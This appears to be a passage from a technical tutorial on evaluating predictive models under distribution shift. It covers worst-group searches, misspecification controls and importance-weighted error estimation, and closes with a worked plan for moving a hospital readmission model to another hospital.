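One evaluation varies the correlation between two inputs. Suppose two yes-or-no inputs are independent and each is "yes" half the time. Keeping 80% of the cases where they agree and 20% of the cases where they differ gives a correlation of 0.6, and swapping the percentages gives −0.6. Each input is still "yes" half the time, so any change in performance comes from the correlation. This is the best test for reliance on unstable features, but the analyst has to guess which pairs of inputs matter.

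An evaluation can miss the instability if its test environments cover too narrow a range of correlations. In the earlier example with $Y=S+S^2$, the model that used the unstable feature $V$ was more accurate as long as the correlation between $V$ and $S^2$ stayed above 0.4, so it would look better in every test environment with a correlation between 0.5 and 0.8. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks have this flaw. Ordinary training often does best on these benchmarks, and models that are more accurate on the training distribution are usually more accurate on other distributions too. They attribute this to test sets that lack the changes in correlation that would reduce accuracy.

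Pooling can hide such changes even when a test set contains them. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used test sets for subsets in which higher accuracy in the training environment no longer goes with higher accuracy in the new one. They found coherent subsets of this kind in several benchmarks. A search for exceptions will turn up some by chance, so an analyst should check any such subset on fresh cases.

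### Searching for the worst group

Instead of choosing the shift, an analyst can search for the most damaging one. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, look for the share $1-\alpha$ of the test data with the highest expected loss. Selecting that share is the same as allowing a density ratio of up to $1/(1-\alpha)$. For a pure covariate shift, the method works roughly as follows:

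1. Split the test data into several parts.
2. For each part, train a second model on the other parts to predict the first model's loss from the inputs.
3. Select the cases with the highest predicted loss until they make up the chosen share.
4. Average the actual losses of the selected cases.

For the line fitted to $x^2$, the worst tenth of the inputs lies within 0.05 of either end. The average error there is 0.0205, higher than in any of the ten windows, because the search can combine two separate regions.

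The second model is needed to keep noise out of the selection. Selecting cases by their actual loss would make a perfect forecast of 10% for routine patients appear to fail badly, because the worst tenth would be exactly the patients who returned. Their squared error is 0.81, compared with 0.09 for routine patients overall.

The method also lets the analyst hold some variables fixed. Subbaswamy and colleagues tested one hospital's sepsis model against changes in how often doctors order a laboratory test, while keeping demographics and the rate of sepsis the same. That hospital ordered the test for 11% of patients, and a second hospital ordered it for 23%. The model's actual accuracy at the second hospital was close to the estimated worst case for a group with that ordering rate. This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison. The shift also isn't a covariate shift, because P(Y|X) changes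 when doctors test more healthy patients and a test order becomes a weaker sign of sepsis.

A search can't evaluate inputs that never occur in the data, and it can miss a small high-loss region if the second model smooths over it. It can also be too pessimistic. In a similar example in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022), the worst case came from ordering fewer tests for sick patients and more for healthy ones, which no hospital would do.

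There is no agreed way to choose how large a shift the search should allow. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (2022) proposes fixing the largest acceptable loss instead and measuring the smallest shift that produces it. If the largest acceptable loss for the line is 0.01, a shift to the worst 46% of inputs is enough to reach it, which corresponds to a density ratio of about 2.2. A hospital can compare that ratio with the density ratios between its own past years of data.

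*Who experiences large model decay and why?* presents SHIFT, a procedure for use when outcomes from both environments are available. SHIFT first tests whether performance has dropped unacceptably in any sufficiently large subgroup. If it has, SHIFT tests whether a change in the inputs or in the outcomes given the inputs could explain the drop, and which variables are involved.

Small subgroups limit all of these searches. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compares two kinds of clinical model across 156 subgroups, only 57 of which had enough cases for an adequately powered comparison. In its simulations, standard confidence intervals became reliable at about 100 cases. Bootstrap intervals also tend to be too narrow in smaller groups, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). *Overcoming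 the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends reporting such groups as unresolved, since a non-significant result in a tiny group doesn't show that the model works there. An analyst who tests many groups also needs a stricter significance threshold, such as the Bonferroni-corrected one in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026).

### Controls that identify misspecification

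A high error in one environment doesn't reveal its cause. Three further fits help to identify it:

| Main cause of the high error | Same class refitted on the test environment | Richer class, same training data | More training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified model | Error falls | Error falls | Little change |
| Harder cases | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Scarce training data | Error falls | Error often rises | Error falls |
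| Y\|X shift | Error falls | Little change | Little change |

The line fitted to $x^2$ shows the first pattern, because refitting the line or switching to a quadratic removes almost all of its error in the last window, while more data doesn't help. The perfect predictor at Hospital B shows the second. At the hospital with the follow-up clinic, refitting lowers the error from 0.122 to 0.114, but we can't expect any model trained on Hospital A's patients to achieve that improvement.

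If the analyst made the environment by sampling on the model's inputs, P(Y|X) is the same by construction and the last row doesn't apply. With a natural split, it is evidence of misspecification if a richer model class closes the gap, but if the gap remains, there are several possible explanations. The richer class may have too few training examples in the region that became common, in which case its error should fall as the training set grows.

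Refitting the same model class on the test environment measures only regret. To find the rest of the approximation error, the analyst also has to refit a richer class there. Each refit requires enough data to fit the model and separate cases to test it on. With 200 cases for fitting, a linear model with 20 coefficients has an expected estimation error of about a tenth of the noise variance, which can hide a small improvement.

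Comparing the error in the test environment with the error in the training environment is a weaker substitute, because the cases may differ in difficulty. *WILDS* (2020), which introduces a benchmark of naturally shifted datasets, reports that practical constraints often ruled out the preferred comparison, so it selects one for each dataset separately. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) avoids refitting by weighting the whole population to match a subgroup's inputs, then comparing the model's performance on the weighted population and the subgroup. If the difference in performance disappears, the subgroup's mix of inputs accounts for it. Like DISDE, this method doesn't show whether outcomes are harder to predict for those inputs or the model is wrong about them.

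### Estimating the error without test outcomes

Often the new environment's inputs are available long before its outcomes. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, estimate the test error by weighting each held-out loss by its density ratio:

$$\hat R_Q=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\ell\big(y_i,\hat f_{-i}(x_i)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss and $\hat f_{-i}$ is the model trained without case $i$. Since that model doesn't depend on case $i$, the weighting identity applies, and the expected value of $\hat R_Q$ equals the expected test error of a model trained on $n-1$ cases. The proof requires no assumptions about the loss or the model, so the result holds for misspecified models too.

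For the single rate of 18%, the average squared error at Hospital A is 0.0964 for routine patients and 0.3524 for complex ones. Weighting the routine patients by 0.25 and the complex ones by 4 gives

$$0.8\times0.25\times0.0964+0.2\times4\times0.3524=0.3012,$$

which is the error at Hospital B, obtained without any outcomes from B.

Sugiyama and colleagues tested the estimate on a misspecified problem, fitting straight lines to 150 noisy points on a curve, with training inputs centred on 1 and test inputs centred on 2. They weighted the training points and used either ordinary or importance-weighted cross-validation to choose the exponent on the weights. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average test error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with the weighted version. Choosing the best possible exponent in each repetition would have given 0.069.

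Like importance weighting, the estimate fails when the overlap is poor, the estimated density ratio is inaccurate or P(Y|X) changes. Even in this successful test, the 150 points had an effective sample size of only about 10. That was enough to choose between lines whose errors differed greatly, but an estimate of any one line's error would be unreliable.

Xu and Tibshirani (2022), in *Estimation of prediction error with known covariate shift*, avoid weights altogether. Their method uses the fitted model to simulate outcomes:

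1. Fit the model to the training data.
2. Use it to generate artificial outcomes, including noise, for both the training inputs and the test inputs.
3. Refit the model to the artificial training outcomes.
4. Measure the refitted model's error on the artificial test outcomes.
5. Repeat many times and average.

A second version adds the simulated difference between test and training error to a standard estimate of the error on the training inputs. In simulations with covariate shift, both versions were much less biased than cross-validation. The table gives the size of the bias as a percentage of the average test error:

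| Model | Cross-validation | Direct version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares, 10 inputs | 77 | 6 | 7 |
| Lasso, 10 inputs | 45 | 6 | 4 |
| Lasso, 50 inputs | 48 | 12 | 6 |
| Logistic lasso, 10 inputs | 45 | 23 | 11 |
| Logistic lasso, 50 inputs | 54 | 37 | 23 |

The method's weakness is that it generates outcomes from the model it is testing. The model class is therefore always correct in the artificial data, and approximation error disappears. For the line fitted to $x^2$, the method would treat the line's misses as noise with variance 0.0056 and, with plenty of data, predict an error of about 0.0056 in every window. Importance-weighted cross-validation would give the correct 0.0151 for the last window. Xu and Tibshirani acknowledge that in their logistic simulations, no estimate resembled the true error when they combined covariate shift with a badly misspecified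 model. In their linear simulations with some squared inputs, the method still had less bias than ordinary cross-validation.

They also tried the new method on 1,887 yearly records of violent crime in US states, with 42 demographic inputs. When they split the records at random, cross-validation estimated the test error well, with a mean squared discrepancy of 0.006. When they assigned whole states to training or testing, the discrepancy rose to 0.572. The new method reduced it to between 0.415 and 0.473, depending on the version. Most of the discrepancy remained, perhaps because the relation between demographics and crime differs between states.

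### Tuning on the test environment

A well-designed test environment loses its value if it influences the model. The obvious way this happens is through choosing settings by their test score, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists subtler ones, such as choosing settings after looking through the test data or repeatedly adjusting a method to raise a published benchmark score. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) recommends that researchers disclose any selection on the test environment and limit access to its data. It also introduced DomainBed, which tested 14 methods under one protocol. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) recalls that most of the gains reported before DomainBed had come from inconsistent evaluation.

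*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used two large image collections to compare ways of choosing a model's settings. Choosing them separately for each test environment raised average accuracy by 0.07 to 1.26 percentage points over choosing them on training data. Using the same settings for three test environments reduced that advantage by 35% to 79%. These gains are small, but many of the differences between competing methods are small too.

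Pretraining can also leak information. Many image networks start from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that resemble some of the test images. On a dataset of office and household objects, Yu and colleagues got 67.9% accuracy by training only the last layer of such a network and 65.5% by training all of it, so much of the performance in the new environment came from ImageNet rather than the training environments. When the network was pretrained on ImageNet without the labels, training all of it gave 57.3% accuracy, compared with 43.4% for training only the last layer.

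### A plan for one model

Suppose a hospital with records of 20,000 stays has built a logistic regression to predict 30-day readmission, and a second hospital wants to use it.

1. **Set the limits first.** List the plausible shifts, such as older patients, longer stays and a different link between age and length of stay. Decide how much regret is acceptable, for example 0.01 in squared error.
2. **Fix the model.** Train on 15,000 stays and choose every setting using those stays alone. Measure the average error on the other 5,000 as a baseline.
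3. **Make the environments.** Divide the 5,000 test stays into five groups by age and, separately, into five by length of stay. Then sample two more environments in which the correlation between age and length of stay is stronger or reversed. For a forecast near 18%, the squared error varies by about 0.25 from patient to patient, so measuring an environment's error to within 0.02 takes about 600 patients.
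4. **Search for the worst quarter.** Use half of the test stays to learn which inputs go with high losses, and measure the error of the worst quarter in the other half. That leaves about 625 patients and covers density ratios of up to 4.
5. **Report the spread.** Give the average error, the stability error corrected for sampling noise, and the worst error with its confidence interval and number of patients. List any group of fewer than 100 patients as unresolved.
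6. **Run the controls wherever the error is high.** Refit the logistic regression on the training stays that belong to that environment. Train boosted trees on all 15,000. Retrain the original model on a quarter and a half of the stays to see whether its error is still falling. These comparisons are more precise than those between environments because all the models predict for the same patients. If refitting and the trees both lower the error by more than 0.01 and more data doesn't, the logistic regression is misspecified in a way that matters, and the trees are the better candidate.
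7. **Check the second hospital's inputs.** Count the patients who fall outside the range of the training data. For the rest, estimate the density ratios, the effective sample size and the importance-weighted error. If the effective sample size is below about 600, the estimate is too rough to rely on.
8. **Run the model silently.** Record its forecasts at the second hospital without showing them to clinicians until at least 600 patients have known outcomes. If the actual error is well above the weighted estimate, P(Y|X) has probably changed or the weights are poor, and the model needs refitting on local patients. A match is reassuring but not conclusive, since a Y|X shift can leave the raw error unchanged, so compare the forecasts with the actual readmission rates among similar patients as well.
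9. **Keep checking by group.** Once the model is in use, track its errors by age and length of stay. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that performance can change for some kinds of patient while the overall score stays the same.
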